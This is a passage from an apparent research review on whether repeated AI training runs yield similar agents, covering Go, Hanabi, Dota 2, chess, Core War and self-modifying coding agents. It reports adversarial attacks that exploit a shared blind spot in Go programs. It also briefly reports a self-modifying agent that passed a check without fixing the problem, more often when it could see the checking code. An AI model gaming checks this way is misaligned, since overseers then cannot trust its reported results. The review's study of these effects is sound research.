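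A simple model called a Pólya urn shows how strong this effect can be. A generator starts with one gap task and one stump task, then keeps adding tasks of either kind. The chance that the next task is a gap task equals the share of gap tasks so far. In every run this share eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. The first few choices largely determine where it settles, although the rule favours neither kind of task.

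Now let the generator choose a fraction r of the tasks by tossing a fair coin. If s(m) is the share of gap tasks after m tasks, the expected share after a larger number n is approximately

s(n) − ½ ≈ (s(m) − ½) × (m/n)^r

The early imbalance now fades, but it can fade very slowly. If half of the tasks come from the coin, the expected imbalance halves when the number of tasks quadruples. If only a tenth do, the number of tasks must grow about a thousandfold to halve it. A broad source of tasks can therefore remove the effect of an early accident in principle, yet still leave it in place throughout a realistic run.

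Unlike the urn, real generators also counteract the effects of their earlier choices. POET discards courses that have become too easy and favours novel ones, and XLand rejects tasks the agent has mastered, so both steer agents away from what they already do well. Limits on how hard a task can be have the opposite effect. For example, XLand's agent must already beat a random player on a task before it can train on it, so an agent that cannot begin a certain kind of task may never practise it. Accidents that leave an agent without a basic skill therefore seem the most likely to last.

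Variety can help such an agent if another task teaches the missing skill. The kneeling walker learned to stand because POET happened to generate a course with stumps and later transferred the new skill back to flat ground. The hide-and-seek results also fit this idea, since varied worlds helped agents reach later stages, but they are not direct evidence that variety makes runs more alike. Direct evidence would require running many seeds in both narrow and varied worlds and comparing how much the results vary in each.

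Choosing tasks at random would remove the feedback, but the agents would probably perform worse. When Stooke and colleagues removed XLand's adaptive generator in one experiment, performance fell by about 65%. The generator's choices also changed considerably during training. It selected stronger opponents and more competitive games in the later generations, although nobody had programmed it to favour either. Stooke and colleagues plotted these changes for only one agent per generation, so it is unclear whether they would have been the same in another lineage.

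Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), two of whom had worked on both versions of POET, raised this as a safety problem in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They warn that small changes at the start of an open-ended search may have unpredictable effects, but they also think higher-level regularities may exist that developers could exploit. They propose forking such a search after a fixed time and measuring how far the forks diverge.

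Researchers could also use forks to isolate the generator's contribution, by letting some forks generate their own tasks and training others on the sequence of tasks recorded from a single fork. If the forks with their own generators diverged much more, the likely cause would be feedback between agent and generator. If both groups diverged equally, the differences would more likely come from the training itself.

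## Game-playing agents trained more than once: Dota 2, chess, Go and Hanabi

Self-play could also let an early accident shape later training, although the three hide-and-seek runs went through the same stages. More evidence comes from Dota 2, chess, Go and Hanabi, where researchers have trained an agent more than once or tested a weakness found in one agent on agents that other teams trained. The work on the first three games dates from 2019 to 2024, while research on Hanabi and similar cooperative games has continued into 2026.

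### Dota 2: a second agent for a fifth of the computation

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five each defend a base. In April 2019 OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions 2–0. A few days later it played 7,257 online games against the public and won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once.

OpenAI Five came from a single run, which Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, date from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. During those ten months the game's publisher changed the rules, and the team changed the network and what it could observe and do. Starting again after every change would have cost too much, so the team used a method it called surgery. Each surgery turned the old network into one that fitted the new setup and, where possible, behaved exactly as before:

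new policy(o) = old policy(o) for every observation o

Here a policy gives the probability of each action. When the team enlarged a layer or added an input, it could meet this condition exactly, and when it changed the game itself, it could do so approximately. Training then continued from the altered network. The team performed more than twenty surgeries.

The team trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch on the final setup to check how much time and computation surgery had saved. Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with about 770 for OpenAI Five. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second.) Berner and colleagues give Rerun's dates as 18 May to 12 June 2019, but also say it took two months. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped it.

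Rerun was not a rerun in the sense used here, because OpenAI Five never had one fixed training recipe to repeat. The result suggests that OpenAI Five's complicated history had held it back, since it had levelled off at a skill level that Rerun passed with a fifth of the computation. But Rerun also used the final settings from its first day. With only one agent of each kind, nobody can tell how much of Rerun's lead came from better settings, from avoiding surgery or from luck.

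The comparison is good evidence that the final recipe can produce a champion-level player again. It provides very little evidence about whether the recipe would produce the same behaviour, because a win rate measures the agents' relative strength, not how they play. Two agents with the same habits and skill would each win about half their games, so a 98% win rate shows, if anything, that the two differed.

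OpenAI Five had a recognisable style. Early in training it sought large group fights and had no way to recover if it fell behind. It later learned to avoid fights and gather resources when losing, but Berner and colleagues say that it kept many of its early characteristics. These could easily depend on a run's history. To test this, the team would have needed to train several agents on the final setup and compare their styles. To learn whether weaknesses recur, it could have tried the tactics of the 29 winning teams against Rerun. Some habits would recur in any case because the designers built them in. For example, hand-written scripts decided the order in which characters bought items, and the reward included points for collecting resources.

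### Chess: two replies to the same opening

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely from self-play. Its network gives each possible move a probability, and a search then looks ahead, concentrating on the moves with higher probabilities. Training adjusts the network to predict which moves the search will select.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, compared how networks from four runs with different seeds replied as Black to the Ruy Lopez opening. The table gives the probabilities of each network's replies after a million training steps, before any search.

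| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 (the Berlin Defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Two runs settled on the Berlin Defence and two on the pawn move. McGrath and colleagues, who include the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, see no major theoretical difference between these replies, so the choice probably had little effect on playing strength. Even so, no run divided its choices evenly, probably because self-play reinforces small early leads, much as in the urn model of task generators. The search spends more effort on a move the network already favours, and the network then learns to favour it more. This would explain the table, but the four runs do not test it.

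An earlier paper, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), reported that AlphaZero strongly preferred the Berlin Defence. That was a fair description of one network, but two of the four later runs did not share the preference. Four runs are too few to show how common the preference is. If the runs are independent, two out of four is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

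The runs were more alike in other ways. All four networks almost ignored the bishop move. McGrath and colleagues also measured how widely three of the networks spread their probability over White's 20 possible first moves. An untrained network gives all 20 about equal probability. After training, the spread was equivalent to an even choice among roughly seven moves in two runs and eight in the third.

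McGrath and colleagues also tested, at each stage of training, whether a simple formula could be used to calculate a chess concept, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, from the activity in each layer of the network. In a second run, the concepts could first be calculated at about the same stages of training and depths in the network. This looks more encouraging for safety tools that read a network's activity than the two Picbreeder skulls did, but the test was weaker. The researchers fitted new formulas to each network, so their result does not show that a formula fitted to one run would work on another. They also tested only concepts that people had already defined.

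The runs may have agreed as much because they shared a training method as because they played the same game. In the few surviving games from before 1800, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and players took up a wider range of first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero instead started with every move about equally likely and then narrowed its choices. People also long thought the Berlin Defence slightly inferior, whereas the AlphaZero run that the researchers followed in detail came to prefer it soon after mastering the basics.

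### Go: a weakness that many programs shared

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacking program in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not the network's weights.

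The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games even when KataGo searched enough to play far better than any human. The attacker was not a good Go player in general, since human amateurs could beat it.

Like KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are superhuman programs that learned by self-play, but other teams trained them separately. Wang and colleagues tested the attacker on both without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should almost never beat such programs. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because it still planned its moves by predicting KataGo's.

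People could adapt the strategy better than the attacker could. One member of the team, an expert player, learned it from the attacker's games and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero. He also won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo on a public server. Other players then used it successfully against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The weakness was therefore much more widespread than one would have guessed from the attacker's own win rates.

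Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already put the first into practice by adding positions with such rings to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker and the defender took turns learning to beat each other. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network. The table shows how often each program lost to an attacker that had been trained further against that program or a close relative. All three programs searched equally deeply.

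| Defending program | Relation to the original KataGo | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in May 2024, with ring positions in its training | later state of the main run | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | fork of the main run | 42% |
| Transformer program | separate run with a different network | 78% |

The two KataGo versions share a history with the original, so they may have inherited the weakness. The transformer could not have inherited it, because Tseng and colleagues trained it from scratch on its own games. When the transformer searched less deeply, even the original attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against it.

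KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness came from convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore misjudge large groups. The transformer's losses show that the weakness doesn't require a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, or perhaps deep learning in general. An agent that plays only against copies of itself may never meet an opponent that builds these rings on purpose. But the transformer's training closely followed KataGo's, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

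The weakness varied mainly in its details. Successful attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. The retrained defenders usually beat the attackers they had trained against, but lost to new ones that used a slightly different ring. Even saved states of the same KataGo run had somewhat different weak points. Wang and colleagues trained one attacker against an earlier state and another against a later, stronger one, and each did better against the state it had trained against.

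This safety finding did carry over to other runs, including runs with different code and networks. KataGo's problem alone was good reason to test every other strong Go program for it. But a program that withstood the original attack could still have the flaw. KataGo's developer trained the program until it consistently beat the original attacker, and new attackers still found the same kind of flaw. Developers who know of a failure in one model should therefore repeat the old test on the next model and also search for new versions of the failure.

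### Hanabi: agents that cannot play with strangers

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players try to play coloured, numbered cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can see their partners' cards but not their own. They can give a limited number of hints, each pointing out all the cards of one colour or one number in a partner's hand. Good partners also give hints extra meanings, such as "play your newest card".

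A smaller game shows how agents can come to give the same signal different meanings. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game for two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and signals "on" or "off". Bob then guesses the animal, and they score 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong.

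There are two perfect conventions. "On" can mean cat and "off" dog, or the reverse. Nothing in the game favours either convention, so chance decides which one a run learns. Each earns 10 points when both players come from the same run. If Alice comes from a run with one convention and Bob from a run with the other, he is always wrong. When the two conventions are equally common, the average score between independent runs is

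½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0

Alice can also pay 3 points to show Bob the animal, which lets him guess correctly regardless of the convention he learned. This earns 7 points with a partner from any run, but agents trained by self-play don't choose it because a private convention earns 10.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found the same problem in Hanabi. They trained twelve agents with each of four methods, then paired agents from different runs, a test called cross-play. Two of the methods also trained agents to predict whether their own cards were playable.

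| Training method | Average score with itself | Average cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Ordinary self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents trained by ordinary self-play cooperated almost perfectly with copies of themselves but very badly with each other. In one pair, an agent gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

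Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, prevents many of these conventions by using the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible relabellings. Ordinary self-play maximises the score J(π₁, π₂) of two players who train together. Other-Play instead maximises

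average over all relabellings φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

During training, the colours are therefore randomly relabelled for each player separately. If one player uses a red hint to mean "play your first card", the partner may see the hint as blue or green, so the two can't rely on a private meaning for red. In the cat-and-dog game, both signalling conventions average 0 with random relabelling, while showing the animal earns 7, so the agents learn to show it.

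Other-Play cannot remove a convention that stays the same under every relabelling. For example, one of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Such an agent still confuses a partner that never learned the rule.

Other-Play also helped agents cooperate with people. Twenty members of a board game club played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The trial was small and the players were not experts, but 15 of the 20 scored higher with the Other-Play agent and two scored the same with both.

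### How much of the gap comes from the seed

The score of 2.52 mixes the effect of a new seed with the effect of a different network design. Each group of twelve agents contained four network designs with three seeds each, so only two of an agent's eleven partners had the same design. Hu and colleagues also report that the self-play agent they used with people averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their seeds. They had chosen that agent for its good cross-play, so its score is probably higher than is typical, but it shows that changing only the seed doesn't always ruin cross-play.

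Forkel and colleagues provide a cleaner test because the agents in each group differed only in their random seeds. They used a standard training method with a bonus for unpredictable choices, and compared a small bonus with a larger one. They trained four agents for each setting, or five in the five-player game.

| Players | Small bonus: with itself | Small bonus: cross-play | Larger bonus: with itself | Larger bonus: cross-play |
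|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

With the small bonus, changing the seed was enough to ruin cooperation, especially in larger groups. The larger bonus almost eliminated the gap in games with up to four players. On its own, the agents' performance with copies of themselves would have given little reason to prefer the larger bonus.

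The cat-and-dog game shows why one setting can matter so much. Leave out Alice's option of showing the animal, and suppose the players begin with slight tendencies towards a convention. Alice signals "on" with probability ½ + a for a cat and ½ − a for a dog. Bob guesses "cat" with probability ½ + b after "on" and ½ − b after "off". Their expected score is then 40ab. If the bonus is α times the entropy of each player's choices, a standard measure of unpredictability, then for small a and b the score plus the bonus is approximately

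40ab − 2α(a² + b²) + a constant

When a and b are equal, this becomes (40 − 4α)a² plus the constant. If α is below 10, a slight shared tendency raises the total and grows, and the sign of a + b at the start determines which convention wins. If α is above 10, the tendency lowers the total and dies out from any starting point. The recipe therefore determines whether an accident at the start has a lasting effect. The value of 10 depends on the points at stake in this game and does not apply to Hanabi, where Forkel and colleagues set α to 0.05 or 0.08 for their larger bonus.

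They proved more generally that, in any cooperative game of this kind, a large enough bonus makes training end at the same policy from every starting point. The proof assumes idealised training, with exact gradients and a separate adjustable probability for every action in every situation. In practice, the researchers also removed the randomness after training by making each agent always take its most probable action.

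Separate runs can agree on a poor policy. If showing Bob the animal deducts 8 points, Alice and Bob still earn 2 when he guesses correctly, more than the 1 point Alice can get by ending the game early. But when the bonus is high enough to prevent private conventions, Bob guesses too unreliably for Alice to risk losing the 8 points, so she learns to end the game. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so high that the agents could barely learn.

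*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), by Darius Muglich and colleagues, makes Other-Play easier to use by having agents discover useful relabellings instead of relying on designers to supply them. With only 11 learned relabellings, the agents worked well with partners from other runs.

In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) used the game Yokai to test whether new seeds are an adequate substitute for the larger differences between independently written programs. They wrote 22 versions of an Other-Play training program, varying details such as the type of network, the learning-rate schedule and the initial weights, and trained eight seeds of each. They discarded 11 versions whose agents played too poorly with themselves. Among the rest, pairs of agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points and pairs from different versions 4.85, a difference well within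 the margin of error.

In this case, reruns with new seeds predicted the effects of small code changes well. The result may not apply to ordinary self-play, because Other-Play is designed to remove the arbitrary choices that make runs incompatible. Larger changes to the training setup can have larger effects. In Hu and colleagues' Hanabi experiments, agents trained with basic Other-Play cooperated almost perfectly when they all had the simplest network, but less well when their networks were more complicated.

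### Does strength recur while habits vary?

Across the four games, agents from different runs seem to reach similar strength and share blind spots, but their conventions and some of their preferences vary from run to run. The evidence for this pattern is partial and uneven.

The best evidence that repeated training produces similarly strong agents comes from Hanabi, where each of Hu and colleagues' methods produced twelve agents with very similar self-play scores. Dota 2 adds one retrained agent, which used a different training procedure from the original. But researchers had already made all of these procedures work. In Yokai, half of Wolski and colleagues' versions failed to produce competent players, and even in one of the versions they kept, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker players than the rest.

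Strength also means different things in different games. In a two-sided contest such as chess or Go, a perfect strategy guarantees at least a certain result against any opponent, from any run. No strategy in a cooperative game can guarantee this with every partner, because the result also depends on whether the partner understands it. Dota 2 has elements of both, since each team must cooperate to beat the other. Copies of one network controlled all five characters on OpenAI Five's team, so any private conventions among them would have caused no trouble in its games against Rerun. A team with some characters controlled by each agent would have tested cross-play.

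As with the *E. coli* populations, a simple explanation for the rest of the pattern is that selection or training determines whatever affects the score and leaves other features to chance. This fits the chess runs, which all rejected the bishop move but split between two replies of similar value. It also fits Hanabi, where many conventions earn almost the same score in self-play.

The Go programs fit this explanation less well. Misjudging a ring of stones barely affects an agent's results if its opponents never exploit the mistake, so self-play put little pressure on the programs either to make it or to avoid it. If chance decided such traits, some programs should have judged the rings correctly, but the attack worked on program after program. This is probably because a convention requires a choice between equally good options, whereas the Go programs all lacked the same skill. Similar learning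 methods may fail in similar ways when training doesn't teach a skill. An unwanted behaviour that doesn't affect the training score may therefore vary from run to run, but developers can't assume that it will.

The evidence for shared blind spots is also narrower than the number of Go programs suggests, because it concerns one weakness in one game and the programs all learned in broadly similar ways. Researchers may also be more likely to publish an attack that works on several programs than one that works only on the program where they found it. Tseng and colleagues, for example, found another attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, that won 91% of games against a version of KataGo with defensive training. Showing whether weaknesses usually recur would require listing the flaws found in one run, then searching equally thoroughly for each of them in many others.

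## Programs evolved by language models: Core War and self-modifying coding agents

The Go programs may have shared a weakness because they all learned in similar ways. When a language model writes the programs, there is a more direct reason to expect separate runs to produce similar results. If every run uses the same pretrained model, a new seed changes the model's random choices but not the kinds of programs it tends to write.

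### A language model in place of random mutation

In classical program evolution, software inserts, deletes or replaces pieces of code at random, and most of these changes break the program. Many researchers now ask a language model to change the parent program instead, and keep the rest of the search the same. The model's edits usually make sense as code, which can greatly speed up the search.

They are also less varied. If pᵢ is the probability that the next edit is edit i, two runs in the same state make the same edit with probability

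p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If two independent runs each choose from 1,000 equally likely edits, the chance that they make the same edit is 0.1%. If the model chooses one particular edit half the time, the chance is at least 25%. Two runs can therefore take the same path even when selection does not make them converge.

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied such habits by removing selection. They gave a model a small program for steering an agent around a grid, asked for one mutation, accepted any valid result and repeated this 300 times. They tried 50 wordings of the request, each with three starting programs. To compare structures, they reduced every program to a skeleton that keeps the loops and conditions but omits the specific actions and directions.

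In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations led back to a skeleton the chain had already visited, so such a chain found only about 20 new skeletons in 300 mutations. Random mutation from the same starting programs showed no comparable convergence. Step size may explain part of the difference, because random mutation can replace a large part of a program at once.

A chain may keep returning to a few forms that other chains don't share. Gurkan and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence of agreement between runs. In one program-writing system, independent runs tended to cluster around similar structures. In another experiment, models repeatedly turned text into images and images back into text, and 700 separate trajectories ended in 12 dominant visual motifs.

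### Core War and the Digital Red Queen

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The computer's memory is a ring of 8,000 cells, each containing one instruction, and the simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Code and data share this memory, so warriors can overwrite each other's code. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash. Some warriors scatter fatal instructions through memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for an opponent's code before attacking it.

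In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved Core War warriors, using GPT-4.1 mini to generate the variation. The first round searches for a warrior that beats a given starting warrior. Each later round searches for one that does well in a battle against all the earlier winners. If N warriors fight for T time steps, the surviving warriors share N/T points equally at each step, so a warrior gains by staying alive and by eliminating others.

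Within a round, the search keeps an archive in a grid whose axes are the number of parallel threads a warrior starts and how much of the memory it touches. Each cell holds the best warrior found with that behaviour, and a new warrior competes only with the one already in its cell. A weak but unusual program can therefore survive and lead to better ones. When the researchers replaced the grid with a single cell, the search performed significantly worse.

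The first experiment consisted of 294 one-round searches, each against a different human-written warrior. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 283 of the 294 human-written ones, but on average each evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% of them. A search against one opponent mostly produced a specialist against that opponent.

### What became more alike across 96 runs

The researchers then ran the full search from 96 different human-written warriors and tested the winner of each round against 317 human-written warriors.

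| Property | How the researchers measured it | Change over the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | share of the 317 opponents beaten or tied | rose |
| Behaviour | variance between runs in the scores against each opponent | fell |
| Source code | variance between runs in a numerical summary of the code's text | stayed about the same |

So the runs came to behave more alike without arriving at the same code. The convergence in behaviour was weak. Kumar and colleagues report it as a fitted slope, and say that it does not appear in every run and emerges only when they pool many. The curve they fitted is logarithmic, so convergence slows over time, with the variance falling as much between rounds 1 and 10 as between rounds 10 and 100.

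The result is stronger in one respect than agreement among ordinary reruns, because the searches started from different warriors. But the researchers ran only one search from each start, too few to separate the effects of history from those of chance.

"Behaviour" here means only a warrior's list of results against its opponents, so two warriors can behave alike while using different tactics. As warriors get closer to beating every opponent, their lists must become more alike, whatever tactics they use. The best warriors in the archives tended to start many threads, which suggests that this tactic was widely useful.

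Broad competition is the most natural explanation. A warrior that must beat a growing collection of opponents cannot rely on a trick that works against only one. The shared model, GPT-4.1 mini, may also have contributed. However, the source code remained varied, so the model is unlikely to have kept rewriting the same program. This evidence is imperfect because the variety was measured with a numerical summary of the text, which can also reflect superficial features such as names.

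### One model or four

Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, tested the effect of a shared model more directly. They ran four Digital Red Queen searches in parallel and had them exchange winners after each round. The four searches used the same model in one condition and four different models in another (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5). A third condition gave a single search as many model calls as the four had together.

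| Condition | Share of archive cells filled |
|---|---|
| One search | 63.0% |
| Four searches with the same model | 59.0% |
| Four searches with different models | 80.6% |

Adding copies of the same model did not widen the search at all. The researchers also counted how often a winner arriving from another search landed in a cell that the receiving search had left empty. This happened 9% to 35% of the time when all four searches used the same model, depending on the model, and 42% to 48% of the time when the models differed. Searches using the same model were evidently filling many of the same cells.

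The experiment covers only one game, and searches that exchange winners are not independent runs. It also measures the variety of whole archives, so it does not show whether the final winners of separate runs would have differed more with different models.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In Core War, the program that writes the warriors never changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine removes this limit by evolving coding agents that edit their own code. A coding agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program, which supplies instructions, tools and a way of working through a task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the model's weights fixed and let the agents rewrite the surrounding program. Their search repeats four steps:

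1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, usually reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The search tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

If s is an agent's score and c is the number of its working offspring, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

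1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + c)

An agent with no offspring gets a weight of 0.5 if it solves half its tasks and about 0.05 if it solves a fifth. The weight of the better agent also falls to 0.05 once it has nine working offspring. The search therefore favours good agents but keeps returning to those with few offspring.

Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

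Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored worse than their parents. A variant of the search that always chose the best agent as the parent reached only 39.7%. These results fit the idea that worse agents can lead to better ones, as the harmful mutation did in Avida. But the comparison uses only one run of each search, and the search scored each agent only once, so a small drop in score could also be measurement error.

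In a separate run, one agent earned a perfect score on a check without fixing the problem the check was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues say this happened more often when the agents could see the checking code, so it evidently recurred. They give no counts, however, so we can't estimate how often it would happen in a rerun.

### How much a second run might differ

Zhang and colleagues report three full runs on Polyglot, with an average best score of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If these scores come from the 50-task subset used during the search, they are consistent with results of 38%, 42% and 42%, so the best and worst runs would differ by two tasks. The three runs therefore reached similar scores, but this does not show whether they discovered the same tools.

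On SWE-bench, they report only one full run, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, used the public records to simulate reruns. The simulation assumed that edits neither help nor harm on average. Its values for the variation between edits, the measurement error and the share of working offspring came from the real runs.

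| Version of the search | Best score observed | Median simulated best | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

Random edits followed by selection can therefore produce a steady rise like the one observed, although something else may have produced it. Zhang and colleagues attributed the gap between 50% and 39% to self-modification, but the simulated ranges for those two versions overlap so much that one run of each cannot establish this. The Polyglot runs did show a gap in the same direction, 38% against 28%. The benefit of the archive looks more secure, since the simulated range for the version with an archive does not overlap with the range for the version without one.

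The simulation uses settings taken from the runs it imitates, and a real rerun might have different ones, so its ranges are only a rough guide to how much the result depends on luck.

### The same idea in different code

Some of the search's ideas would probably recur in a second run. Early in the SWE-bench run, three failures, from two software projects and two parent agents, all led to the suggestion that the agent be able to change a range of lines instead of rewriting a whole file. The shared model is one likely reason. Another is that the original agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, a shortcoming many programmers would have noticed.

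The choice of failure generally seems to have had little influence on the edits. Among 145 edits that Rong He could analyse, the new agent solved the task that prompted the edit 8.3% of the time and the parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time. If the edits had responded closely to the failures, choosing failures at random would have given runs another way to diverge. That could happen in a system with a different design. In a controlled experiment, a small model that saw both a failed question and its answer later fixed that question 52% of the time, compared with 27% for its other failures.

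The implementations varied much more than the ideas. Zhang and colleagues show two attempts at finer-grained editing. One agent gained a tool that edits by line or smaller unit, and another, agent 24, gained one that replaces an exact piece of text if it occurs only once. Many later improvements built on agent 24. A rerun might well arrive at finer-grained editing again but build later improvements on a different tool.

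Offspring also inherit their parents' strengths and weaknesses. In the SWE-bench run, about 65% of the score difference between two parents carried over to their offspring, by He's estimate. A typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six, so two agents with similar scores could solve different sets of tasks.

The value of what a run discovers can depend on the model it used. When Zhang and colleagues gave the best SWE-bench agent and the original agent a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent scored 59.5% and the original 19.0%. The best Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, lost almost all of its advantage with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 36.8% to the original's 35.6%. Zhang and colleagues interpret both results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but the Polyglot result is weak support.

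### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system that the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places in the same line of work, chooses parents by how well their descendants perform rather than by their own scores. This resembles potentiation, since an agent's descendants give some evidence of where it can lead. But these descendants all come from one run, and selection affects which of them appear, so they are not an unbiased sample of possible futures.

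*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share experience, which could both weaken the effects of chance events and spread them, as POET's transfers did. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets an agent rewrite the procedure by which it makes new agents. An early change to that procedure could then alter how all the agent's descendants search, which would be another way for the outcome to depend on history. Measuring either effect would take several full runs of each system.

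### Early choices within one session

An agent's early choices can also affect its later ones within a single session. A language-model agent rereads its conversation at every step, so the first file it opens or the first method it tries is still in its context when it makes later decisions. *AGENTGA* (Tan, Chin and Zhang, 2026) illustrates how two sessions with the same starting point could diverge after slightly different first steps. The paper labels this illustration as schematic and not measured, so it is a plausible account of path dependence but not evidence of how large the effect is.

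Their system limits such drift by starting each agent in a new conversation. The agent can read files left by a selected predecessor, including code and records of experiments, but does not inherit that agent's conversation. It can therefore keep earlier work while reconsidering its direction. Tan and colleagues tested the system on 16 data-science competitions, with three parallel lineages in each run.

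Agents that inherited files beat the best earlier solution in their lineage in 505 of 714 contests, while agents that started from scratch did so in 8 of 45. Much of this gap is unsurprising, because agents that inherit files start with a good solution. A fairer test compared whole searches with and without inheritance. On average, searches with inheritance ranked above 71.1% of human teams and those without it above 65.8%, but the uncertainty range for the difference includes zero.

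An early lead predicted the final winner poorly. In 14 runs that lasted at least ten iterations, the lineage leading at the midpoint finished first six times, compared with an average of between four and five expected by chance. The lineages sometimes combined their solutions, which makes a change of leader easier. Tan and colleagues ran the full system once per competition, so these results describe competition within a run. Researchers could measure the drift these results illustrate by forking a session many times after its first few steps.

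### Broad competition against inheritance

Digital Red Queen gives the best evidence for convergence here, since 96 runs from different starting points came to perform more alike. It suggests that competition against many opponents slowly pushes separate runs towards similar results, without making their code alike. The self-modifying agents suggest that inheritance works against convergence. Once many descendants depend on one tool, its peculiarities can persist as long as they barely lower benchmark scores.

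Using the same model in every run complicates both findings, because it can make runs agree on features that don't affect selection. Suppose a model habitually writes code with a certain security flaw, and the tests never check for it. The flaw could appear in many reruns and seem inevitable, yet disappear when the developer switches models. A flaw that began with one unusual edit, by contrast, might spread through most of an archive and be absent from the next run, so rerunning the search with the same model could reveal that it was an accident.

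Researchers could separate the two by following the design of the *E. coli* maltose experiment and starting several runs from the same program with each of several models. Each model also comes from a single pretraining run, and a second pretraining run could have given it somewhat different tendencies.

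## Language models pretrained more than once on the same data

Repeated pretraining of language models is useful evidence because researchers have rerun the whole process and compared the safety behaviour of the resulting models. Complete reruns of systems such as POET and XLand are much scarcer. However, pretraining is not an open-ended search, since the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a fixed collection and the process never generates a new task.

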